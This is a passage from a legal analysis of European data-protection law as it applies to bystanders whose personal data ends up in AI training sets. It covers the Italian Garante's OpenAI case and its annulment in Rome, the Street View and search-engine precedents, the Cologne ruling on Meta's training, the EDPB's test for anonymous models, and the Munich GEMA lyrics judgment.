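The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April on conditions, several of which concerned people who had never used ChatGPT (Chiara, 2025). OpenAI had to tell them about the training, give them a way to object to it, and let them have inaccurate data corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased. The company later confirmed to the Garante that it had offered non-users no opt-out before the authority intervened. Bystanders gained more from the short emergency ban than from the fine that followed. The Cross-Border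 Data Forum, which is critical of how rarely European authorities impose formal sanctions on AI companies, credits the ban with producing a privacy notice, an opt-out and an age check within weeks.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It listed five kinds of violation:

- failing to notify the Garante of the data breach;
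- failing to show that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began;
- shortcomings in its privacy policy;
- having no system to check users' ages;
- not carrying out the information campaign ordered in April 2023.

The legal basis and the privacy policy matter most to bystanders. OpenAI relied on legitimate interest, but its earliest document on that basis was a draft from February 2023, months after ChatGPT's launch, and its formal assessment had no date. The company argued that the GDPR had not applied to it before the launch because it was not yet offering a service in the EU. The privacy policy in force in March 2023 covered only users' data and did not mention people whose data came from the web. OpenAI answered that it had published more than 170 posts, papers and notices about its work since 2016, though a bystander would have had little reason to read them.

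The Garante had also charged OpenAI in January 2024 with breaching the accuracy principle, because ChatGPT could give false accounts of people, but that charge is not among the five violations. On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's European establishment. The Garante considered that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and it sent its files on continuing violations to Ireland. The accuracy charge was probably in those files, since OpenAI had argued that accuracy was now a matter for the Irish authority.

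On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that processes data across several member states normally answers to the authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to that authority if the company sets up such an establishment before a final decision. OpenAI's Irish establishment was recognized in February 2024 and the Garante decided that November, so the case should have gone to the Irish authority.

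The Garante replied that the opinion covered only continuing violations. The court pointed out that, according to the EDPB, the question arises "mainly" with continuing violations, which does not exclude completed ones. It added that the Garante's approach would make an authority's power depend on how it classified each violation, so a judge would have to examine the merits before knowing whether the authority could act.

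After deciding this point, the court did not consider OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal. It made no finding on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on web data or had informed the people concerned. PPC Land reports that the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga also noted this in June 2026, shortly after the full judgment became available.

### Why the open cases are in Dublin

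noyb had tried to keep the Holmen case out of Ireland. It filed the complaint only against the American company, OpenAI OpCo, and argued that the Dublin office made no real decisions about the model. The office shared an address with a centre for new businesses, and a LinkedIn search found 22 employees, most of them in sales or customer support. noyb called it a way to benefit from the Irish authority's "protection by inaction". It also cited the Garante, which had opened a separate investigation into OpenAI's video generator, Sora, in March 2024 without applying the one-stop-shop.

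The argument did not keep the case in Norway, and the Irish authority was in charge by 30 June 2025, according to noyb's published case log. The Rome judgment has since weakened the support noyb drew from the Italian approach, though the court treated the Dublin company as OpenAI's only European establishment without examining which decisions that company makes.

The date-of-birth complaint took a similar route. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Austrian authority attempted a settlement in May 2024 and warned that it would otherwise send the complaint to Ireland. An Irish complaint-handling unit had the complaint by January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its cases, still listed the complaint as pending two years and five months after filing.

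| Complaint | Filed | Authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olejnik: lawfulness, transparency and access | August 2023 | Poland | Under investigation |
| Dutch complainant: access to training data | October 2023 | Netherlands, then Ireland | Closed as settled, May 2025 |
| Schrems: wrong date of birth, access | April 2024 | Austria, then Ireland | Pending, autumn 2026 |
| Holmen: false murder story | March 2025 | Norway, then Ireland | Pending, November 2026 |

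The Rome court's reasoning would also apply to Olejnik's complaint, because he filed it before OpenAI's Irish establishment gained recognition and the Polish authority has not yet decided it. The Italian judgment does not bind that authority, but the court noted that other authorities had already handed their OpenAI cases to Ireland. If Poland does the same, the Irish authority will have to decide whether a controller breaches the GDPR when its model invents facts about someone, and what the controller must do when that person objects.

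## How the law treated people caught by Street View and search engines

Companies recorded bystanders on a large scale long before anyone trained a chatbot. Most of the important rulings concern Google's Street View and search engine, and lawyers now argue about whether those rulings also apply to training data.

### Passers-by on Google Street View

Google launched Street View in 2007. Its cars photograph streets and whoever happens to be in them, and anyone can look at the pictures online. Google's software blurs faces and number plates before publication, but it misses some.

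Street View opened in Switzerland in August 2009. People who recognised themselves complained to the Swiss data protection commissioner, who took Google to court. In March 2011 a lower court ordered the company to make every face and number plate unrecognisable before publication. Google appealed, arguing that nobody could comply and that the order amounted to a ban. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court (Bundesgericht) gave the final decision in *Urteil 1C_230/2011* (2012).

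The court first decided that the pictures contained personal data. Under Swiss law, a person is identifiable if somebody might plausibly make the effort to work out who they are, which depends on the tools available and how much others want to know. Blurring a face does not always prevent identification, because a neighbour may recognise the person from the place, clothes and posture.

Google also argued that passers-by had no claim over their image because they were only incidental to the street scene. The court rejected this as a general rule because a user can zoom in until one person fills the screen. That person is then no longer a minor part of the scene, even if Google never meant to single anyone out. Similarly, the court noted that a photograph of a garden stays online, while a passer-by may only glance into it.

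By the lower court's finding, the blurring software failed in 0.9% to 2.5% of cases. The commissioner counted 20 million published Swiss pictures, so a failure rate of 2% would leave 400,000 of them badly blurred. The court agreed that each missed face was in principle a violation of that person's rights. It nevertheless accepted a failure rate of about 1%, or some 200,000 pictures on the commissioner's count. Many people found Street View useful, most of the pictures revealed little about anyone, and those affected could ask for a correction. But Google had to meet several conditions:

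- It must aim for complete blurring and keep its software up to date with the best available technology.
- Near schools, hospitals, courts, prisons, women's shelters and homes for the elderly, it must make people fully unrecognisable before publication, including their skin colour, clothing and any mobility aids.
- Without consent, it may not publish pictures taken from above two metres that show enclosed gardens or yards a passer-by could not see into. The cameras had been at about 2.8 metres.
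- It must correct pictures on request, quickly and free of charge, without asking for a reason. It must offer a clearly visible link for this and a postal address in Switzerland.
- It must advertise this right in the media at least every three years, and announce new drives and new pictures there too.

The lower court had objected that people can exercise a right to correction only after the violation has happened. The Bundesgericht accepted this delay for ordinary streets, where it expected most violations to be minor. Outside a women's shelter, where a single missed face could do serious harm, it required Google to get the blurring right before publishing the images, by hand if necessary. If that proved too difficult, Google could blur the whole building.

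### What the same cars recorded from Wi-Fi networks

Between 2007 and 2010, Street View cars also recorded data from the Wi-Fi networks they passed. They stored the names, device numbers and locations of home networks. They also took content from unencrypted networks. This content included emails, passwords and documents, according to Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Approval of Injunctive Relief and Cy Pres Settlement*.

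Google announced the collection in May 2010 and called it inadvertent, as Carlton Fields' *Cy Pres Settlements in the Ninth Circuit* recounts. The US Federal Communications Commission reported in 2012 that one engineer had deliberately designed the software to collect the content and had described it in a document he shared with the Street View team. Google as a company may still not have wanted the emails.

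Street maps don't need anyone's emails, so regulators did not look for a tolerable error rate when Google collected them. Hamburg's data protection authority fined Google €145,000 in 2013, close to the €150,000 maximum for a negligent breach at the time. The US Federal Trade Commission closed its inquiry without a penalty. Records obtained by the privacy group EPIC, and described in EPIC's *Ben Joffe v. Google*, suggest the agency thought it lacked the authority to act. Google later paid $7 million to settle with the attorneys general of 38 states and the District of Columbia, EPIC reports.

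People whose data the cars had recorded also sued under the Wiretap Act, the federal law against intercepting communications. The act has an exception for communications "readily accessible to the general public", and Google argued that this covered unencrypted Wi-Fi. In September 2013 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument in *Joffe v. Google*. The court reasoned that Wi-Fi signals do not travel far and that most people lack the expertise to decode them.

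In December the court replaced this opinion with a narrower one, which held only that Wi-Fi data is not a "radio communication". The act largely treats radio communications as open to the public unless they are scrambled or encrypted. Google still lost, but the court no longer ruled on whether data counts as public if a stranger with the right equipment could pick it up. Developers and their critics disagree about a similar question when a crawler copies an open web page.

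The Ninth Circuit's second ruling in *Joffe v. Google, Inc*, from December 2021, records that a three-year forensic investigation was needed to confirm that the 18 named plaintiffs had standing to sue. The case ended in a settlement covering about 60 million people. Google had to destroy the data and set up a $13 million fund, according to JURIST's *US federal appeals court rejects appeal over Google Street View class settlement* (2021). Divided equally, the fund would have given each person about 22 cents before lawyers' fees. The court instead approved payments to nine privacy groups, and absent class members received nothing.

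Bystanders usually can't check whether a training set contains their data, just as the 60 million people had no way to check whether a Street View car had recorded their emails. Someone photographed by Street View can look up the street and find the picture.

### Accessories to a scene, and a home camera

The accessory argument that Google tried in Switzerland has a firmer basis in German law. The Kunsturhebergesetz, a 1907 statute, generally requires a person's consent to publish a picture of them. Section 23 makes an exception for pictures in which people appear only as accessories to a landscape or other place, unless publication would harm their legitimate interests. German courts ask, roughly, whether the picture would have the same subject and character without the person.

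Nuala's face in the regatta crowd would probably pass this test, since the photograph is about the race. It would not pass if the blogger had cropped the picture to her face. The face positions stored with CommonPool let any user crop millions of pictures this way automatically, with much the same effect as Street View's zoom. Because the German rule is about publishing pictures, it offers little guidance on copying them into a dataset and none on a phone number in a footer.

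František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, recorded bystanders on a much smaller scale. After repeated attacks on his house, he put up a camera under the eaves that filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. It saved the footage to a hard disk that only he could access and that recorded over itself when full. When somebody broke a window with a catapult, Ryneš gave the recording to the police, who identified two suspects. One of them challenged the camera's legality.

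EU data protection law does not apply to purely personal or household activities, and Ryneš relied on that exception. In December 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the exception does not cover a camera that films even part of a public space. A private homeowner who filmed people by chance was therefore answerable as a controller. The court added that the law could still take account of his interest in protecting his property and family, including when deciding whether he had to inform the people he filmed. That interest and the small number of people who could see the recordings affected what the law required of him but did not exempt him from it.

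### Google Spain and the search for a name

In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed two notices announcing an auction of Mario Costeja González's property to recover social security debts. Years later, after he had settled the matter, a Google search for his name still brought up the notices. He asked the Spanish data protection authority to act against both the newspaper and Google. It rejected the complaint against the newspaper, which had published the notices lawfully, and upheld the one against Google.

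The CJEU agreed with the authority in May 2014, in Google Spain. Google argued that it only indexed other people's pages, without distinguishing personal data from anything else. The court held that Google was nevertheless a controller, because it decided why and how to run the index. Unlike the newspaper, Google's search engine also gave anyone who typed in a name an organised overview of the information about that person on the web, from which they could build a profile.

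Google therefore had to remove the links from the results for his name, even though the pages stayed online. People asking for this do not have to show that the link causes harm. As a rule, their rights outweigh both the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page by name, though the balance can change if the person plays a role in public life.

The remedy leaves the page online, and searches on other words can still find it. If Nuala had Google remove a race report from the results for her name, someone searching for the regatta could still read it.

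### GC and Others: a ban that depends on a request

Google Spain left open the harder question of how search engines could lawfully index pages about people's health, religion, politics and sex lives. The law bans processing such data, and legitimate interest is not among the exceptions. Read literally, the ban might have made general web search unlawful in Europe.

Four people in France went to court after Google refused to remove links from the results for their names. GC wanted to remove a link to a satirical video montage about an alleged relationship with a mayor. AF objected to an article about a suicide that named him as a spokesman for the Church of Scientology, a post he no longer held. BH had been questioned in an investigation into party funding, which later ended without a trial. ED had been convicted of sexually assaulting children. The French data protection authority closed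 their complaints, and France's highest administrative court referred the legal questions to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

The answer, the CJEU's *Case C-136/17* (2019), is known to lawyers as GC and Others. The court interpreted the directive that came before the GDPR, but took the GDPR into account so that its answers would serve for both. Its reasoning went in steps:

1. The wording of the ban covers every kind of processing and all controllers, and neither law exempts search engines.
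2. An exemption would defeat the purpose of the ban, which is to give stronger protection where processing could seriously interfere with people's privacy.
3. The particular nature of a search engine can still affect the extent of its duties. It is responsible because it shows a link when somebody searches for a name, and not because the data is on another party's page.
4. The ban can therefore apply to a search engine only because of that link, and only through a check that it makes after the person concerned has asked, under the supervision of the authorities.

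The third and fourth steps rest on the statement in Google Spain that an operator must comply within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, had reasoned similarly. Mondaq's *Scope Of De-Referencing* summarises his view that checking pages in advance is neither possible nor desirable.

Once a person requests removal, the ban in principle requires the search engine to remove a link to special category data. The search engine can hardly rely on consent, because the court thought it "scarcely conceivable" that an operator would ask everyone in advance, and a request for removal normally shows that the person does not consent. It may refuse if the person has manifestly made the data public, although the person may still object on grounds relating to their own situation. Otherwise it may keep the link in the results for that person's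 name only if this is strictly necessary for other people's freedom of information. A report of the treasurer's chemotherapy would almost certainly fail that test.

The court applied similar reasoning to data on criminal proceedings, which the GDPR regulates separately. It also held that in cases like BH's, even if a search engine is allowed to keep a link to an old report, it must order the results to reflect the person's current legal position, with pages about the outcome first. It must do this at the latest when the person asks.

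European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) objects that nobody ever established which exception Google had been relying on before anyone asked it to remove links. If the ban on processing sensitive data covers all controllers, a search engine that indexes millions of pages about illness seems to need an exception from the start. If it needs none until somebody complains, the ban works for search engines much like a strong right to object. The court's answer is practical, and arguably sensible for search, but it is hard to derive from the text of the law. It also gives other companies that handle too much data to check a reason to ask for the same treatment.

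Developers of AI models are the most obvious candidates to use this reasoning. The EDPB would let some of them do so under conditions, and a court in Cologne has already relied on the reasoning in a dispute over Meta's training data.

### How well the comparison fits a training set

In the older decisions, courts and regulators repeatedly considered whether the operator wanted the data, whether others could single the person out, how widely the data would spread, what safeguards were feasible and whether the operator would correct a mistake on request. A training set resembles Street View or a search index in some of these respects and differs sharply in others.

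None of the courts accepted that an operator owed nothing to the people it recorded because it had no interest in them, but this lack of interest did make the courts more willing to tolerate mistakes. Clearview AI, an American company, could not claim a lack of interest, because it collected photographs for the faces in them. It copied billions of them from websites and social media, turned each face into a numerical template and sold police forces a service that uses one photograph of a person to find others. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

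Clearview and the curators of CommonPool could both have copied Nuala's regatta photograph from the same blog, Clearview for her face and the curators for a picture with a caption. A developer that trains a language model on the club's website is closer to the curators, since it has no use for her number. But its claim not to want such data is weaker once it knows the data is there, as CommonPool's curators did. Developers also want their models to answer questions about politicians, athletes and authors, so they cannot say that they have no interest in personal data at all.

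Search engines worried the court because users need only a name to find information about someone. Hardly anybody searches a training set by name, which is in the developer's favour. Once the developer puts a model in a chatbot, users can type in a name as they would in a search engine, though the model will have memorized nothing about most private people. The Swiss approach to identifiability is useful here because it considers the effort and tools needed to identify someone. A number that only a skilled attacker can extract from a model is less exposed than one on the first page of search results, but an easy new extraction method could quickly change that, as the unusual request to ChatGPT showed.

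Ryneš kept his recordings on one disk, while Street View and Google Search reached an unlimited audience, and the courts took account of the difference. How far training data spreads varies. One company may keep its dataset private, while anyone can download CommonPool. A model may output a detail to millions of users or to none. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot recall the copies.

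**Safeguards.** Hong and colleagues found that at least 0.85% of CommonPool's images showed a real face that the blurring software had missed. That is just under the 1% the Swiss court tolerated, but the software missed nearly one in ten faces. More importantly, the court accepted errors only alongside stricter care in sensitive places, and CommonPool contained an image of a named child in a hospital bed.

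Google could comply with that condition because it knows where the hospitals are. A curator can and should exclude the websites of clinics and shelters, but sensitive facts also appear on ordinary pages, as the treasurer's chemotherapy did on a rowing club's site. Text also has no good equivalent of blurring. Software can mask a phone number without damaging the sentence around it, but masking every name would remove much of what a model is meant to learn about public life.

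**Correction on request.** The comparison with search engines is weakest here. A search engine can remove a single link from the results for one name, but a model has no link to remove. Deleting the page from the training files doesn't change the weights of a trained model, and neither does filtering its answers. The duty to put the outcome of a case first is also hard to apply to a model. One trained mostly on reports of BH's investigation may go on describing him as a suspect, and the developer cannot rank a later article above those reports. A chatbot that searches the web could at least find that article.

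The reasoning in GC and Others also depends on the search engine's role as an intermediary. Its duties attach to the link because another party published the page and the search engine only helps people find it. A developer copies the page to build its own product, and it alone is responsible for that copying. Attaching its duties only to the chatbot's answers, as a search engine's attach to its results, would ignore the copying, even if training does little harm when no answer reveals the data. Google's users also had a reason to want pages copied, because people use a search engine to find the page itself. Hardly anyone needs a model to have kept a treasurer's phone number, so freedom of information gives the developer a weaker argument for keeping it.

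Requests would also tend to come late, because most people would complain only after the model gave a bad answer about them, and by then the developer would have finished training it.

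## Meta's training on public posts and whether a model holds personal data

A German court has applied the search-engine reasoning of GC and Others to AI training in a case about Meta, which trains its models on what adults in Europe post publicly on Facebook and Instagram. Those posts also name and picture children, as well as people who use neither service. The dispute also prompted the EDPB to decide when a trained model contains personal data. If it does, bystanders still have rights over the model after training ends.

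### From the first announcement to the restart

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises it in the EU, that it wanted to train a language model on adult users' public data. On 10 June Meta told users that training would start on 26 June. A few days earlier, noyb had complained to authorities in eleven countries. The Irish authority and a German consumer association also raised concerns, and Meta postponed the plan.

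National authorities had no common position on such training, so in September the Irish authority asked the EDPB for one. The EDPB responded with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted on 17 December. Meta then revised its plan. After consulting other authorities, the Irish authority made further recommendations, and Meta added safeguards, including a right to object and the removal of some identifying details from the training data. The authority did not forbid the training, but told Meta to report in October 2025 on whether the safeguards worked.

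On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would begin training on 27 May. The data included profile pictures, comments, reviews, activity in public groups, and photographs and videos with their metadata. On 12 May the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction. Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025) cites press reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner had also opened urgent proceedings to stop training on the data of people in Germany for at least three months.

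The court refused the injunction on 23 May, and Meta began training four days later (Taylor Wessing, 2025). According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the ruling is final in the urgent procedure, but the parties can still argue the case in separate main proceedings.

### How the Cologne court weighed the interests

In urgent proceedings a party only has to show that a fact is somewhat more likely than not, and the judges could not refer questions to the CJEU. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the association that sued, has published the judgment. The court asked whether Meta had a legitimate interest, whether it needed the data, and whether the interests of the people concerned outweighed Meta's.

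The court readily found a legitimate interest, because commercial aims count and Meta had described a specific product, a chatbot that would answer questions, draft text and take account of regional customs. On necessity, the association argued that Meta could use synthetic or anonymised data, or only people's conversations with its chatbot, and that it had to justify each item of data. The court saw no alternative that would reliably work as well. It also refused to set conditions that nobody could meet, because the EDPB had accepted that legitimate interest can justify training.

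The balancing depended mainly on how seriously training affected people and whether they could have expected it. The court thought training on posts would rarely cause new social or professional harm, because the posts were already public and search engines could find them. It set aside harm the finished model might cause, such as spreading disinformation, because people could sue over that separately. But it took into account that the model might memorize someone's data and repeat it to a very large number of users, and that Meta could remove data from a trained model only to a limited extent.

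The court found that users could reasonably expect Meta to train AI on what they had posted since 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement. They could not expect this for older posts, because much of the public had long been unaware that companies train AI on large amounts of data. Meta pointed out that other AI companies scrape the web, but the court replied that an industry's practices, which may themselves be abusive, do not determine what people can reasonably expect.

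For older posts the court therefore relied on the safeguards. Facebook users could make all their posts non-public with one setting, and Instagram users could make their accounts private. They could also leave everything public and object to the training. They had about six weeks to decide, and Meta had notified them in its apps and by email. The association reported cases in which objections had failed, but the court accepted a sworn statement that the process worked apart from the usual errors.

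The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the decision convincing. The decision gives less support to developers who scrape the open web. The court discussed scraping as another way for Meta to collect data and considered it a much more serious interference because Meta's safeguards would not apply.

### People who had no way to object

These safeguards protect account holders. The position is different for someone who appears in another person's post.

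| Whose data it is | Could the person expect training, according to the court? | Who could keep the data out? |
|---|---|---|
| A user's own posts since 26 June 2024 | Yes | The user |
| A user's own earlier posts | No | The user |
| Someone else's data in a user's post | The court did not rely on this | Only the account holder |
| Anyone's data on the page of a school, nursery or company | The court did not rely on this | Only the institution, by making the post non-public |

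The court acknowledged these gaps. If an account holder neither objects nor makes a post private, a person who appears in it cannot stop Meta from training on it, whether or not they use Facebook. Institutions have no right to object. If Nuala's rowing club posts the regatta photograph on its Facebook page with a caption that names her, she would have to persuade the club to hide or delete the post before Meta copies it.

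Meta calls this material "first-party data", which is misleading for people like Nuala. The EDPB uses that term for data that a controller collects from the people it concerns, and "third-party data" for data it gets from anyone else. Meta would get Nuala's name from the club, so it would be third-party data. The EDPB also tells authorities to consider whether people know that their data is online, and people in someone else's photograph often don't.

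Children are in a similar position, because Meta uses only adults' accounts but parents, schools and clubs post pictures of children. The court expected some of these pictures to enter the training data despite Meta's precautions, but did not consider this enough to stop the training. In a 2023 case that the EDPB cites, the CJEU was more sceptical of Meta's processing of user data. It doubted that product improvement could outweigh the interests of users who cannot reasonably expect such processing, particularly if they are children.

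The Cologne court allowed training on other people's data because it considered the interference fairly slight. It relied on the view of Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority that a detail which occurs only once, and on which the developer does not train repeatedly, will probably disappear in the mass of data. That fits experiments in which models rarely reproduced such details, but it hardly applies to a child whose name and photograph appear in dozens of posts. Meta also told the court that it would exclude the data of people who asked for deletion from later training, so that the information would fade. This is plausible if Meta continues to train the same model, but it would not change copies that other people have already downloaded.

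### Special category data that arrives unasked

The court was certain that the posts included special category data. The CJEU defines this category broadly, to include facts that a reader can infer about the user or somebody else, and even false information. In the 2023 Meta case, the CJEU also held that if a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban in Article 9, unless an exception applies.

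A user who writes publicly about their own illness has "manifestly made public" that fact, so an exception in Article 9 applies. But nobody can give up this protection on another person's behalf, so the exception does not cover a post about a friend's illness. Read literally, Article 9 would therefore have prohibited the training.

To avoid this, the court relied on GC and Others, in which the CJEU applied the ban to search engines only after a request from the person concerned. The Cologne judges held that if a developer does not seek out sensitive data, the ban likewise needs "activation" by a request to remove the data from the post or the training set. They considered the CJEU's stricter rulings different because those concerned personalised advertising and online pharmacy orders.

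The court also relied on the EU's AI Act of 2024, which states the aim of making Europe a leader in trustworthy AI. It reasoned that Europe could hardly lead if one sensitive item made a huge dataset unlawful. EU legislators knew that developers scraped the web and would collect some sensitive data, yet they passed no special permission for it. The court concluded that the legislators must have thought none was needed.

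Before the court published its reasons, the law firm Loschelder (2025) objected that legitimate interest cannot justify processing special category data, which requires an exception under Article 9(2). The idea of activation resolves that objection only if the comparison with search engines holds, and the comparison is weakest on late removal. The court admitted this and again relied on the low risk of harm. The person must also know about the post to make a request.

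The argument from the AI Act is even weaker. The court noted that the act leaves the GDPR unaffected, so the legislators' silence may only mean that they left the problem to the GDPR. The CJEU has also held that Article 9 applies whether or not a controller is looking for sensitive data, while the Cologne exception depends on whether it is. The judges expected that the CJEU might have to settle the point in the main proceedings. The EDPB did not analyse special category data in its opinion, but it repeated the CJEU's rule on mixed datasets.

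### The argument that a model holds no personal data

Meta accepted that its training data contained personal data, but the trained model may or may not contain any. If it does, the GDPR applies whenever a company stores the model, runs it or passes it on, and a bystander's request for access or erasure can cover the model itself. If it does not, her rights cover only the training data and whatever the chatbot says about her.

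The Hamburg authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. In its view, tokens and weights do not point to a particular person as the identifiers the CJEU has dealt with can, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers. When a chatbot outputs a name with a correct phone number, the output is personal data, but the authority did not regard this as proof that the model had stored it. It added that extraction attacks may take disproportionate effort or break the law, in which case they would not count as a realistic means of identifying someone.

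The authority concluded that storing a language model is not processing of personal data. It also concluded that people can request access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not for the model itself, and that unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful. The training itself must still comply with the GDPR, so the Hamburg commissioner could hold this view and try to stop Meta's training in 2025 without contradiction.

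The point about tokens doesn't show that a model holds no personal data. The individual letters in a printed phone book don't identify anyone either, but the book contains personal data because a reader can put them together. The argument about effort is better, but its strength depends on how hard the data is to extract. By the time the paper appeared, researchers had extracted real contact details from ChatGPT at little cost.

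### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

Five months later, the EDPB rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. It holds that information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read, and that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. Some models cannot be anonymous because their purpose is to provide data about people in the training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice. For all others, authorities must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if two things are both true:

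- the likelihood that someone with direct access to the model could extract personal data about people in the training set is insignificant;
- the likelihood that someone obtains such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

This must hold for every person whose data the developer used, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Suppose a developer trains on data about 100 million people, and a determined user can extract details about one in a million of them. The average risk is tiny, but the model would reveal details about 100 people, so it would not be anonymous. A near-zero average extraction rate, such as the one Luo and colleagues found for email addresses, is therefore not enough. The version of ChatGPT that gave out contact details in 2023 would almost certainly have failed this test.

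Whether a model counts as anonymous also depends on who can access it. Authorities may expect less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one that anyone can download. A developer that releases a model openly therefore cannot rely on an output filter to make it anonymous.

### The evidence a developer must show

It is up to the developer to prove that its model is anonymous. An authority that cannot confirm the claim from the developer's documents may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. Nuala would not have to extract her own number first. The EDPB lists evidence that an authority can examine, without making any item compulsory or decisive:

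- how the developer chose its sources, and whether it left out unsuitable ones;
- whether it filtered out irrelevant personal data or replaced names with pseudonyms;
- whether it trained the model in a way that limits memorization, for instance with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record can change the model much;
- how often and how thoroughly it tested the model against known attacks, including extraction, membership inference and reconstruction of training data;
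- records of who ran the tests, how and with what results, and of the ratio between the amount of training data and the number of parameters.

The EDPB warns that passing a test shows only that a model resists the attack tested. The choice of test therefore matters a great deal, as the experiments on ChatGPT and on membership inference showed.

### What follows if the training was unlawful

If an authority finds that a developer had no legal basis for training, it can fine the developer, temporarily restrict processing or order deletion of the unlawfully used data. If that is impossible, it can order deletion of the whole dataset or the model itself. The measure must be proportionate, and the authority may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. The EDPB distinguishes three situations for later use of the model.

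| Situation | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data and the same company uses it | The authority decides case by case. If the company relies on legitimate interest, the unlawful training counts in the balancing. |
| The model contains personal data and another company uses it | That company must have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a violation. |
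| The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the unlawful training does not affect its use. |

The Hamburg authority's reasoning would put every large language model in the bottom row. In the EDPB's view, a model belongs there only if its developer proves that it is anonymous, and a data protection authority can still punish the unlawful training. The developer could then keep the commercial benefit of data it had no right to use. That is unsatisfactory, but Nuala would lose little if a model that cannot reveal anything about her stayed in use. National law can be stricter. The EDPB cites a provision of the Italian data protection code that bars the use of unlawfully processed data.

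Companies that build products on someone else's model have the most reason to study the middle row. If a court or authority has publicly ruled against the developer, these companies cannot claim they didn't know. How closely they must check depends on the risk to the people in the training data.

### The 2026 draft on anonymisation

When it wrote the opinion, the EDPB referred authorities to criteria for anonymous data from 2014. It proposed new ones in July 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the public could comment until 30 October. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat data as anonymous if it meets three criteria, and require closer analysis if it fails one:

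- **No Record Isolation:** the data contains no unique combination of details that belongs to one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere.
- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data.

Language models do not contain separate records, so the No Inference criterion matters most for them. The EDPB mentions that someone might prompt a model with information about a person and get new information back. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it can affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the data under examination and could not come from general knowledge. A reader might guess from the statement "Green is a popular colour" that a man called Connor likes green, but the statement is not Connor's personal data.

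This is the difference between recall and guessing. To test for it, the EDPB proposes comparing what two models reveal about Nuala. Both are trained the same way, one on the original data and the other on the same data without anything about her.

Suppose a model trained on Nuala's data and one trained without it are both prompted for her email address. If the address is her first name and surname at Gmail, and both models give it correctly in 30% of attempts, the answer comes from general patterns and does not show that the first model contains data about her. If the address begins with "coxswain52", and only the model trained on her data gives it, in 20% of attempts, that model contains personal data about her.

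Nobody will retrain a large model for each person who asks. The EDPB would first ask the controller to trace how the model produced its conclusion, and proposes the comparison if that is impossible. If the original data is gone, the controller may instead show that general knowledge would have been enough to produce the conclusion. The overlap cue that Luo and colleagues calculated is a check of that kind that takes little compute, because it measures how much of an address the name already reveals.

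The draft also helps developers by not counting an attack if the attacker can only guess which of its results are right. A stranger would learn almost nothing from the lists of mostly invented phone numbers that Luo and colleagues obtained unless they could check each number. But the data is personal if the attacker can reliably identify even one person.

Other parts of the draft weaken the Hamburg authority's argument about effort and illegality. A legal ban on an attack normally counts in the developer's favour, unless there is good evidence that attackers ignore it. A contractual ban does not count as a legal ban, so a chatbot's terms of service can only supplement technical protection. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would want to identify the people in the data.

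Anonymous data can also become personal again if the risk to a person is no longer insignificant, and the controller is responsible for any processing from then on. The EDPB expects identification to become easier as techniques improve and more information becomes available, and thinks AI agents will make attacks cheaper. A company that only offers a chatbot can respond by changing or withdrawing the model, unlike one that has published the weights.

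### Memorized song lyrics in Munich

A German copyright case deals more directly with what a model contains. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over song lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that the models had memorized the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word when given simple requests.

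On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) largely upheld GEMA's claim against OpenAI. It held that the lyrics memorized in the model were a reproduction under copyright law, and that the chatbot's output was another (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). OpenAI relied on an exception that lets companies copy works for text and data mining. The court accepted that this covers assembling a training set, but not training the model. It also held OpenAI liable for damages (LG München I, 2025).

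According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Munich court considered it irrelevant that OpenAI's models do not store lyrics as readable text. It was enough that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in a form that users could reproduce. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the models often gave the next token of the memorized lyrics a probability close to 100%.

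A model that gives each token of a 50-token passage, such as a verse, a 98% probability produces the whole passage in about 36% of attempts. At 50% for each token, it does so about once in a quadrillion attempts.

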